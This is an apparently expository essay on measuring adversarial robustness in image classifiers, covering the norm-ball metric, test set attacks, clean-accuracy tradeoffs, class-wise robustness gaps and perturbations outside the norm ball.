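By 2018 Goodfellow, who had helped create the metric, was urging researchers not to treat it as a model of real attacks. "The norm ball is not the real game", he wrote. The lecture calls norm-ball games "toy" games and compares them to drosophila, the fruit fly that biologists study because it is convenient. Goodfellow thought the problem was worth studying as basic research because it could be stated clearly in one line and was so difficult that defenders kept losing, although it had little bearing on most practical security problems. He thought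 a practical way to measure performance in more realistic scenarios would be among the most useful contributions anyone could make to the field.

Goodfellow had hoped that some simple idea, perhaps Bayesian neural networks, would solve the toy game without having been designed for it. Such a method might also have worked on inputs that nobody could label automatically, and in that case the norm-ball score would have been evidence of broader robustness. By 2018 he judged the outcome disappointing. The best results, for both certified and uncertified defences, came from optimising the performance measure directly, and those defences failed to generalise outside the norm ball.

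## What if the attacker chooses the example and repeats it?

An attacker who can choose which examples to submit may not need to modify them. In the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong, then submits that one repeatedly. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues used this attack to check the rules that defence papers assume. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on unmodified test images, so all of them were vulnerable unless an extra rule prohibited the attack.

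The expectimax metric doesn't capture this attack because each test image appears only once. On a test set of 10,000 images, one misclassified image adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, however many times an attacker could use it.

Searching for a mistake takes no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues looked on Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The app was reasonably accurate on everyday photographs, but users had fooled it with ordinary objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, and with a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably knew nothing about the app's design.

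### How many errors the attack causes

Suppose the model is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer to the same input, and its clean error rate is r. The attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. If the attacker can make m submissions in total, Goodfellow counts the first 1/r as wasted and the rest as errors:

$$\text{share of errors}\;\approx\;1-\frac{1}{rm}.$$

His example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with r = 0.02 and an attacker who can make 10,000 submissions, the size of the test set. The attacker needs 50 tries on average to find an example the model gets wrong, then repeats it, so the model gets about 99.5% of the submissions wrong.

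This approximation assumes that the search always takes its average length. The exact share isn't in Goodfellow's paper, but it is easy to derive. Submission number t is an error if the attacker has found a mistake by then. The attacker has found nothing only if the model classified t fresh examples correctly in a row, which has probability (1 − r)^t when the examples are independent. Averaging over all m submissions gives

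$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big[1-(1-r)^t\Big]\;=\;1-\frac{(1-r)\big(1-(1-r)^m\big)}{rm}.$$

The table compares the two formulas for 10,000 submissions.

| Clean error rate r | Goodfellow's approximation | Exact share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 9,500 | 5% | 38% |
| 1 in 97,000 | below zero | 5% |

The formulas agree when the attacker has far more submissions than the search needs, but they give different answers for how low a developer must keep r, the clean error rate. Goodfellow calculates that limiting the share of errors to 5% would require r to be roughly 1 in 10,000. But some searches end early. With r at 1 in 9,500, the attacker has a 65% chance of finding a mistake within 10,000 tries, and the exact share of errors is about 38%. To reach 5%, r has to be near 1 in 97,000, about ten times lower than Goodfellow's figure.

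Even that 5% is an average over very different outcomes. In about nine deployments out of ten, the attacker finds nothing and the model makes no errors. In the rest, the attacker finds a mistake, on average about halfway through, and repeats it, so the model gets every later submission wrong.

### Random answers and refusals

A developer might try to stop the repetition by making the model's answers random, so that for each input the model gives each label with a fixed probability. An image that fooled the model once may not fool it the next time, so the attacker has to keep an estimate of the error rate on each image tried so far. The attacker also has to decide when to stop looking for a better image and keep using the best one found.

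Randomness slows the attack down but doesn't stop it. If a model gives an image its true label with probability 30%, one particular wrong label with probability 45%, and other wrong labels the rest of the time, an attacker who keeps submitting that image causes errors 70% of the time. Whenever a wrong label is more likely than the true one, the true label's probability must be below 50%, because the two can't add up to more than 100%, so the error rate on that image is above 50%. Goodfellow concludes that randomness can't bring the long-run error below 50% unless the model's most likely answer is correct on every input.

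Randomness also creates errors that a deterministic model wouldn't make. If a random model gives an example's true label 60% of the time, it is wrong the other 40%, but a version that always gave the most likely label would be right every time.

If r counts only wrong answers, a model can lower it by abstaining, since a model that may refuse to classify an input will presumably refuse many of the inputs it would have got wrong. Suppose a model with an r of 0.02 learns to abstain on nine out of ten of its mistakes. The attacker now needs 500 tries on average to find a wrong answer, up from 50, but by repeating that input can still cause errors on about 95% of 10,000 submissions.

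Goodfellow attributes all these failures to the model staying fixed while the attacker learns. He calls any fixed model a "sitting duck", even one that answers randomly. This argument doesn't apply to a model that remembers past inputs and abstains on repeats, because its behaviour changes during use.

### Targeted attacks and white-box attackers

The test set attack is much weaker when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. Goodfellow adjusts for this roughly by dividing r by the number of classes, k. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with an r of 0.02, this raises the average search from 50 tries to 500. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and a 9% error rate, the attacker would need about 11,000 tries, still fewer than the 50,000 images in the usual test set. A speech recogniser outputs whole sentences, so k is enormous and the attack is not very effective even against an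 undefended model.

Dividing by k assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the classes. A classifier is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for an airplane, so some targets will be easier to hit than this assumption implies. Random answers also help more against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones. Even if the attacker's target is the most likely label on some image, its probability may be as low as 1/k, so the attacker can't count on succeeding half the time.

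A white-box attacker can test inputs on a private copy of the model until the model gets one wrong, then submit that input to the live system. If the model is deterministic, the error rate is 100% from the first submission. Any adversarial example will work, not just a natural mistake. Black-box attackers can get some of this advantage by submitting adversarial examples made against their own models, which raises their success rate above r.

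Whether an attacker can search depends on the setting. Goodfellow considers a guarded building where a face recognition system admits only people on a list, and an intruder wears glasses with a pattern designed to fool it. An intruder who keeps coming back with new glasses is likely to be arrested, so the expectimax error is a useful measure here. It is roughly the share of people who could get in with the right glasses. But if the attackers can buy the same system and test it at home, they can first look for someone who can get in with the right glasses, and a low error rate only makes that person harder to find.

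His second case is a detector of fake images that is 99% accurate on randomly chosen ones. A propagandist can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags. Almost any damaging picture will do, so the propagandist needs only one that passes. The detector might even make things worse by lending that picture credibility.

### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

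Adversarial training generally doesn't lower the clean error rate and often raises it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a defence that raises it makes a model more vulnerable to the test set attack than no defence. Bunzel measured the loss in clean accuracy in July 2026 by comparing the RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers. The table converts each clean error rate r into 1/r, the average number of tries an attacker needs to find a mistake.

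| Track | Robust model with average clean accuracy | Most robust model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm | 12.5% error, 8 tries | 6.4%, 16 tries | 0.5%, 200 tries |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm | 8.2%, 12 tries | 4.5%, 22 tries | 0.5%, 200 tries |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.4%, 3 tries | 24.9%, 4 tries | 3.9%, 26 tries |
| ImageNet | 26.9%, 4 tries | 21.2%, 5 tries | 9.0%, 11 tries |

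Part of the difference arises because the best ordinary models use newer architectures. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same architecture, the average loss on the main CIFAR-10 track fell from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points. The smaller loss corresponds to about 20 tries for the ordinary model and 8 for the robust one. About half the comparisons across the four tracks had to use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one, but restricting the CIFAR-10 comparison to exact matches gives a similar loss of 7.9 points.

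The loss varies by method. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, had the smallest gap to the best ordinary model on that track, at 4.3 points. An attacker would need about 21 tries to find MixedNUTS's first mistake.

How much these differences matter depends on how many submissions the attacker gets. With 10,000 submissions, the test set attack is disastrous for both models, causing 98.0% errors on the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 99.9% on a robust model with average clean accuracy. If the operator blocks an account after ten submissions, the attacker has a 5% chance of finding a mistake in the ordinary model and a 74% chance in the robust one. The robust model's higher clean error rate does the most harm when the attacker has few tries or each try is risky.

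### Would fewer errors be a defence?

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that "Degrading test error should be assumed to make a system less secure." They reasoned that a model that makes mistakes on more inputs should be easier to attack, whatever method the attacker uses. They therefore wanted researchers to reduce both the clean error rate and the volume of the input space in which the model makes mistakes.

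Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed on this point and wrote a separate subsection to say so. In his view, the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each original, and the set of all such images has zero volume. Yet most undefended models fail on a large share of them, and an attacker can find them easily. He thought it mattered more whether attackers can easily find an error, whether they can repeat it, and whether it also occurs in other models.

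He also objected to deciding whether a defence is worthwhile by its clean error rate alone. In his view, developers should weight clean errors and errors under attack by how often they expect an attacker. An example from his work with Kannan and Kurakin compares an undefended model with one trained by adversarial logit pairing. The defended model is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and use the small changes it was trained against. That figure also depends on the ten-step attack used in the experiment.

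The same calculation works for current models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has an error rate of 6.4% on clean images and 24.7% under AutoAttack. It can be compared with an ordinary model that has a clean error rate of 0.5% and, as is typical without adversarial training, fails on every image under attack. The robust model's error rate is 5.9 points higher when no attacker is present and 75.3 points lower when one is, so it makes fewer errors overall if attacks account for more than about 7.3% of inputs.

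That calculation assumes the attacker must start from random images. Under the test set attack with 10,000 submissions, the robust model's error is 99.9% and the ordinary model's is 98.0%. The ordinary model is then better with or without an attacker, so the robust model would not be justified however often attacks occurred. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' warning about defences that lose clean accuracy, at least against an attacker who only repeats natural mistakes.

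Reducing clean error is not necessarily enough. In the 2019 paper, Goodfellow replied that for any r above zero, the share of errors approaches 100% as the number of submissions grows. He also doubted that r could fall far enough to protect even a short deployment. Some images are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would sometimes get them wrong, and this minimum error rate is called the Bayes error rate. Goodfellow thought it was well above 1 in 10,000 for many tasks. The exact formula strengthens his argument because limiting errors to 5% actually requires r to be about 1 in 97,000. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data has an error rate nearly 500 times higher.

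(The argument from the Bayes error rate has a weak point. An image that people also find ambiguous may be of little use to an attacker who wants an obvious mistake.)

No ordinary benchmark could confirm that a model meets such a standard. If the true error rate were 1 in 97,000, the model would make no mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images about nine times out of ten, but a much worse model could easily get the same perfect score.

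### Errors that random testing never finds

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a synthetic experiment to test what happens when the clean error rate is far lower than any image classifier has reached. They trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each example is a random point on one of the spheres. The correct label depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so this setting avoids the labelling problem of image tests.

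The team trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million more, and found no errors. They then ran projected gradient descent from random starting points, moving each point back onto its own sphere after every step so that its label stayed correct, and this time they found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

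A simpler network shows how errors can be both extremely rare and easy to find. After a rotation of the axes, it computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates of a point z,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2,$$

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum is greater than 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 weights α lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. When the team trained this network on a million points, 325 of its weights fell outside that range. It still made no errors on 20 million random points, and the team estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

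The wrong weights rarely matter because a random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average of the weights and the errors in individual weights cancel out. But an attacker can pick a coordinate whose weight is above 1 and put the whole length there. The sum then equals that weight, and the network assigns the point to the wrong sphere.

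As this example shows, a very low clean error rate can protect a model from an attacker who guesses, but not from one who can search its structure. These two attackers are often conflated in the dispute. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, an attacker who submitted a billion random points every second would need about 3,000 years to find a mistake, so the test set attack is hopeless even though r is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights needs only one submission. In their July 2018 paper, Gilmer and colleagues cited the sphere experiments as evidence that an adversary can reliably find errors even when the test error is below 10⁻⁸.

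Training on the average loss can even introduce such errors. The team set all of the simpler network's weights correctly and then continued training. The average loss fell further, but the worst loss rose quickly. After 1,000 steps, the network had adversarial examples again.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues also found support for reducing the clean error rate. They proved that on these spheres, any model with a given error rate must have errors within a certain average distance of a random point, however those errors are arranged. If μ is the error rate on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions, the greatest possible average distance is approximately

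$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The networks they trained came close to this limit. On this task, the only way to push errors substantially further away is to make fewer of them.

However, the limit rises slowly as errors become rarer. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 1% to 1 in 10 million, raises the limit only from about 0.10 to 0.23. Zero errors is attainable on this task, since the simpler network learned correct values for all its weights when it trained on 50 million points instead of one million. But its structure suited the task exactly, and no one has such a structure for photographs.

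The link between error rate and distance is also weaker for real images. For MNIST, the team constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. This leaves room to make a digit classifier more robust without lowering its clean error rate, as adversarial training has done.

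### Cats and cars

An attacker may be able to choose the class of image to submit but not the exact image. The expectimax metric averages over all classes, so a model with a decent average can still be very weak on one of them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared the classes in CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each. They trained a ResNet-18, a widely used network, with and without adversarial training, and attacked both versions with projected gradient descent at an ε of 8/255.

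| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Clean error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Error under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 40.8% | 34.3% |

The model's average error under attack was 56.4%, so a benchmark would report a robust accuracy of 43.6%. But its robust accuracy was 66% on cars and 17% on cats. Adversarial training also raised the clean error on cats by 23.5 points and on cars by 4.3 points. An attacker using the test set attack with pictures of cats would need about three tries to find a mistake, compared with nine against the ordinary model.

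Xu and colleagues traced the effect to the training objective, which minimises average error. They analysed two classes whose examples form round clouds of different sizes. The more spread-out class is harder to classify. Guarding against changes of size ε is equivalent to moving the clouds closer together, so they overlap more. Most points in the overlap come from the compact class, so the boundary with the lowest total error gives that class more of the overlap. In this model, adversarial training therefore lowers the clean error of the easy class and raises that of the hard one.

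The pattern has persisted in newer models. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined 22 models from RobustBench and found that "cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, while "automobile" was the strongest in 10. Models with higher overall robustness tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. The paper uses each model's confidence margin to calculate a lower bound on the change needed to fool it, and scores robustness as the average of that bound over images rather than as robust accuracy. The gap is the difference between two of these averages, so some of the increase may reflect higher scores overall.

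Researchers who try to close the gap now often report accuracy on the worst class alongside the average. This is difficult on datasets such as CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have many classes but only 100 and 50 test images per class, respectively. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) follows an earlier paper in using the worst 10% of classes for these datasets, partly because accuracy on the single worst class is so low.

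Worst-class error is closer to the true worst case than the usual average. In the notation of the expectimax formula, it is

$$\max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_c}\Big[\max_{d\in S}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x+d)\neq c\}\Big],$$

where D_c is the distribution of examples in class c. The attacker chooses the class and the change, but chance still picks the image within the class. For the model in the table, this raises the error from 56.4% to 82.7%. An attacker who could also choose the cat would raise it to 100%.

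### Easy and hard starting points

Some images also take more work to attack than others, but the expectimax metric counts an image as broken whether the attacker needed one query or ten thousand. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) studied black-box attackers who pay for each query, risk being detected, and want to fool the model on some of their images, no matter which.

The number of queries needed varied widely between images. In one experiment on an ordinary ImageNet model, the attack needed an average of 14,828 queries per image, but only 1,522 for the easiest tenth. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the figures were 933 and 51. An attacker who could recognise the easy images in advance would need about 90% fewer queries or better.

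To find them, Suya and colleagues made adversarial examples against three local models and recorded how many of the three each example fooled and how many steps it took. They assumed that an image that was easy to attack locally would also be easy to attack on the target. They submitted the most promising examples first, using one query for each. They started a search that took many queries only after these ran out, working on the remaining images and using the target's output scores to guide each change.

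They tested the method on a robust CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, with 1,000 images to choose from. The table shows the average number of queries needed for a given number of successes.

| Successes wanted | Easiest images first, as predicted | Perfect knowledge of which are easiest | Random order, full attack on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 24,054 |
| 20 | 54 | 20 | 49,372 |
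| 50 | 218 | 50 | 125,327 |
| 100 | 826 | 108 | 251,917 |

Ranking the images explains only part of the gap between 20 queries and 24,054. The random attacker uses thousands of queries on images where the attack never succeeds, while the other attacker first tries every option that takes few queries. If both submit only one ready-made example per image, ten successes take 101 queries in random order and 20 in ranked order. Ranking therefore cuts the number of queries by about 80% at this stage, and most of the remaining difference comes from postponing the searches that take many queries.

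Ranking also helped after the easy successes were gone. When the attacker tried images in random order, fooling the model on ten more took 26,336 queries. Sorting the images by how close the target model already was to an error reduced this to 1,248. Sorting didn't always help, though. On ImageNet, when the attack started from the original photographs, the same sorting gave little improvement over random order, and the first success took more queries.

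## Which attacks fall outside the permitted changes?

The maximum in the expectimax formula covers only the perturbation set. A model with 100% robust accuracy makes no errors inside the norm balls around the test images, but it could misclassify every input outside them and still get the same score.

An attacker can leave the ball with a change that people would hardly notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a picture one pixel to the side, which for most images is a large change in any of the usual norms. Where black meets white, the move can change a pixel by 255 brightness levels, about 32 times the limit of 8 on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

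### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start from what real attackers can do. They sorted attackers by whether the attacker chooses the starting point and by what the attacker has to preserve.

| Kind of freedom | Starting point | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Random | The same example, with changes no person can detect | None found |
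| Content-preserving change | Random | The same example with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools a face recognition camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | Anything that carries a particular content or function | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
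| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The norm ball fits none of these exactly. It comes closest to the indistinguishable change, since the starting point is random and the changes are small, but it approximates even that poorly. It excludes the one-pixel shift, and a larger ε doesn't solve the problem, because images at the same distance from an original can look almost identical to it or obviously different.

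Gilmer and colleagues also found no real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable. Attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, but if a subtle change doesn't work, they can try a cruder one or a different starting point. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping. In the last three rows of the table, the attacker isn't bound by either of the metric's restrictions, the random starting point and the perturbation set.

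### Visible changes that keep the content

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with ε = 0.3. As of July 2018, nobody had broken this network with changes within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues wanted to see what a content-preserving attacker could do, so they allowed any change that left the original digit clearly recognizable.

The first attack changed only the background, meaning pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel (one with a value above 0.7). It could change these pixels in any way, and it reduced the network's robust accuracy to 0%. The second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the network or its training data, and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

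The background attack changes images so much that a norm ball large enough to include the altered images would also include digits of other classes. Raising ε therefore can't make the metric cover this attack.

Rotations and shifts are more ordinary changes. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. An attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on each image. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks and of networks trained against maximum-norm attacks.

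| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, norm-ball training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, norm-ball training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 99.3% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73.3% | 51.2% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Worst on the grid | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

Norm-ball training helped a little against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it made the network much more vulnerable, mainly to shifts. Under shifts alone, the MNIST network trained this way had 34% accuracy, compared with 90% for the ordinary network. Under rotations alone, both scored 71–72%.

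The bottom row is still an expectimax score, but with a different perturbation set, and changing the set also changed which attacks work. A 200-step gradient attack left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 62.7% accuracy, doing far less damage than ten random tries. Mądry and colleagues had found that local maxima of the loss inside a norm ball have similar heights. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues found many low maxima where a gradient attack can get stuck.

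Developers can train a network to handle these changes. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random transformations of each training image and trained the network on the one it handled worst. They also classified each test image by a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly moved copies. Together, the two methods raised worst-case accuracy from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet.

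### Adding more perturbation sets

If the trouble is what the perturbation set leaves out, an obvious remedy is to train on several sets at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried this and used two scores for the result. For perturbation sets S₁ to Sₙ, the average error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d\in S_i}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+d)\neq y\}\Big],$$

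and the error against an attacker who can pick the most damaging set for each image is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d\in S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+d)\neq y\}\Big].$$

If two kinds of change each break 40% of the images, but never the same ones, the first score is 40% and the second is 80%. Tramèr and Boneh considered the second score more natural for security.

The CIFAR-10 experiment combined the maximum norm with the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes over all pixels and so lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. A network trained only on the maximum norm had a robust accuracy of 71.0% under that norm, but 16.4% when the attacker could use either. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image raised accuracy against either attack to 61.1%. A network trained only on the ℓ1 norm scored 66.2% under that norm, so 66.2% was the most one could hope for from a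 single network facing both attacks.

Results were worse on MNIST, where robust accuracy with three norms was only about 50%, although separate networks could resist each norm well. Part of the reason was gradient masking. The network had learned to ignore faint pixels, which protects it against small changes to every pixel but also gives gradient attacks in the other two norms no gradient to follow. The network therefore looked robust to those norms during training, but attacks that don't use gradients broke it.

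Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict is unavoidable for some data. In their example, labels are +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features each lean towards it by a small amount η. An attacker with a maximum-norm limit of 2η can reverse the lean of every weak feature but can't flip the strong one. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can flip the strong feature without changing the weak ones.

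A +1 example after the maximum-norm attack has the same distribution as a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack. In both, the strong feature usually equals +1 and the weak features lean towards −1, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. No classifier can therefore have an average error below 50% over the two attacks, and always answering +1 gives an error of 50%.

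Covering each set of changes separately is also not enough if an attacker can mix them. Tramèr and Boneh used part of the permitted change for a rotation and shift and the rest for a maximum-norm change. For networks trained on both kinds of change, this reduced robust accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing the two norms on CIFAR-10 had a smaller effect, reducing robust accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

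Training for several norms now takes less computation than it did. According to *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Croce and Hein showed that robustness to the maximum and ℓ1 norms is enough to give robustness to the norms in between, so developers can fine-tune on those two alone. But this only helps against attacks the developer has thought of.

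In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them on attacks not used in their training. They proposed six attacks for testing defences built against the maximum or Euclidean norm. One was an ℓ1 attack, one warped the image and one altered its JPEG compression data. The other three covered the image with fog, snow or a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The attacker optimised the details of each attack, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

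Attacks differ in strength, so the team compared each model with the best result that adversarial training against the same attack could achieve. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

$$100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the model under }A\text{ at }\varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training against }A\text{, tested at }\varepsilon_k}.$$

A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained for that attack. The table's last column averages the scores for the six unseen attacks.

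| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, maximum norm | Score, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Maximum norm, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Maximum norm, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Maximum norm, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean norm, ε = 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the maximum-norm limit from 4 to 16 improved the score on that norm and lowered the score on unseen attacks. A developer who looked only at the usual metric would have chosen the model that generalised less well. Training on both norms at once took twice the computation of training on the Euclidean norm alone and reached 50.9, which was hardly better.

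Kang and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks seems too harsh given their own figures. Euclidean training more than tripled the undefended model's score. It helped against every unseen attack except fog, even though several of those attacks look nothing like a small Euclidean change. Still, models trained for a particular attack scored above 80 on it, so a wide gap remained. Methods other than norm-ball training can also improve scores on this test. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits and uses no adversarial examples, raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its clean accuracy.

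### When the change alters the true label

A norm ball can also be too large and include changes that turn one digit into another. The original label y stays fixed as the correct answer, so a classifier that correctly identifies the new digit counts as wrong.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of failure in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true class hasn't, which is the failure the expectimax metric tests for. It is too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true class has changed. One of their attacks turns a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

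To make such images automatically, the team took a test digit and found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. Then they moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit permitted. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and the team counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

With a maximum-norm limit of 0.3, the automatic attack changed people's answers on 21 of 100 images. At 0.4 it changed their answers on 37, and the hand-made changes succeeded 88% of the time. The result at 0.3 weakens Goodfellow's argument for this limit, which relied on the distances between MNIST digits of different classes. MNIST digits are all centred and straightened, and an image can look like a 5 to people without being in the dataset, so the distance from a 3 to the nearest 5 in MNIST overstates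 how much the 3 has to change to look like a 5.

The attack even worked on a certified defence. A proof guarantees that this network classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when people would no longer give the changed image that label.

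Robust training made this failure more common. On the images whose label had changed at 0.3, an undefended network gave people's new answer 33% of the time, and the network trained by Mądry's method never did. That comparison used only about twenty images, but the team also trained a series of networks with increasing ε and found that the larger the ε, the less often the network agreed with people. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

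No choice of ε avoids both failures if the norm does not match human judgement. Suppose the nearest image of another class is at distance 0.3 from a digit, but a harmless change, such as a thicker background smudge, is at distance 0.5. A model trained with a limit below 0.3 may still fail on the smudge, while a limit of 0.5 trains it to ignore the change of class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this defect is as hard as the classification task, because such a measure would make it possible to label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

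How much this affects today's benchmarks depends on the size of the ball. For CIFAR-10, the paper cites experiments in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another, but the leaderboard's limit is 8/255. For ImageNet, it cites a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain, but the leaderboard's limit is 4/255. Label changes are probably much rarer at the leaderboard's limits than on MNIST, though they would become a problem if researchers raised ε to make the test harder.

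### Measurements on newer models

All the results so far come from models built in 2020 or earlier. The norm ball has hardly changed since then. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still uses it to define an adversarial change. Newer measurements of whether norm-ball training helps with other inputs are mixed.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) cites several experiments in which researchers altered images to change how a robust network responds to them, and found that the changes affected people too. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that images designed with robust networks controlled activity in the visual brain more strongly than images designed with ordinary networks. Robust networks therefore seem to have learned some of the features that biological vision uses, although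 their training objective covers only small changes to pixels.

*SCOOTER* (2025) offers a weaker hint. It presents a framework in which people judge adversarial examples whose changes are not bounded by a norm. It tested existing attacks on a ResNet-50 trained against norm-ball attacks, called their performance "lackluster", and recommended the model as a challenging baseline for attacks meant to go unnoticed by people.

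How well robustness carries over to other changes also depends on a model's architecture and pretraining, even among models with the same norm-ball training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six datasets, always against maximum-norm changes of up to 4/255. It then tested them under the maximum, Euclidean and ℓ1 norms and on random corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, ahead of the now more popular attention-based designs.

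The results of Reznik and colleagues' own experiment are less favourable. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers and looked for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, so that one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". A search algorithm adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, instead of changing pixels directly. The resulting pictures contained object-like shapes and were not limited to a norm ball around a photograph. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

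Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made to target it. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants about 86% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

The four scores were bound to average 50%, because two classifiers disagree on each picture and a person has to side with one of them. The experiment could have shown one classifier scoring well above the others, but none did. In a simulation where people shared one classifier's category boundaries, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%.

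Seventeen other robust models, which the search had not targeted, give a fairer measure of the general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Agreement is presumably higher on ordinary photographs, since these pictures were still ones on which robust models disagreed. Reznik and colleagues did not include ordinary classifiers in the comparison, so their figures can't show whether norm-ball training had moved the models closer to people or further away.

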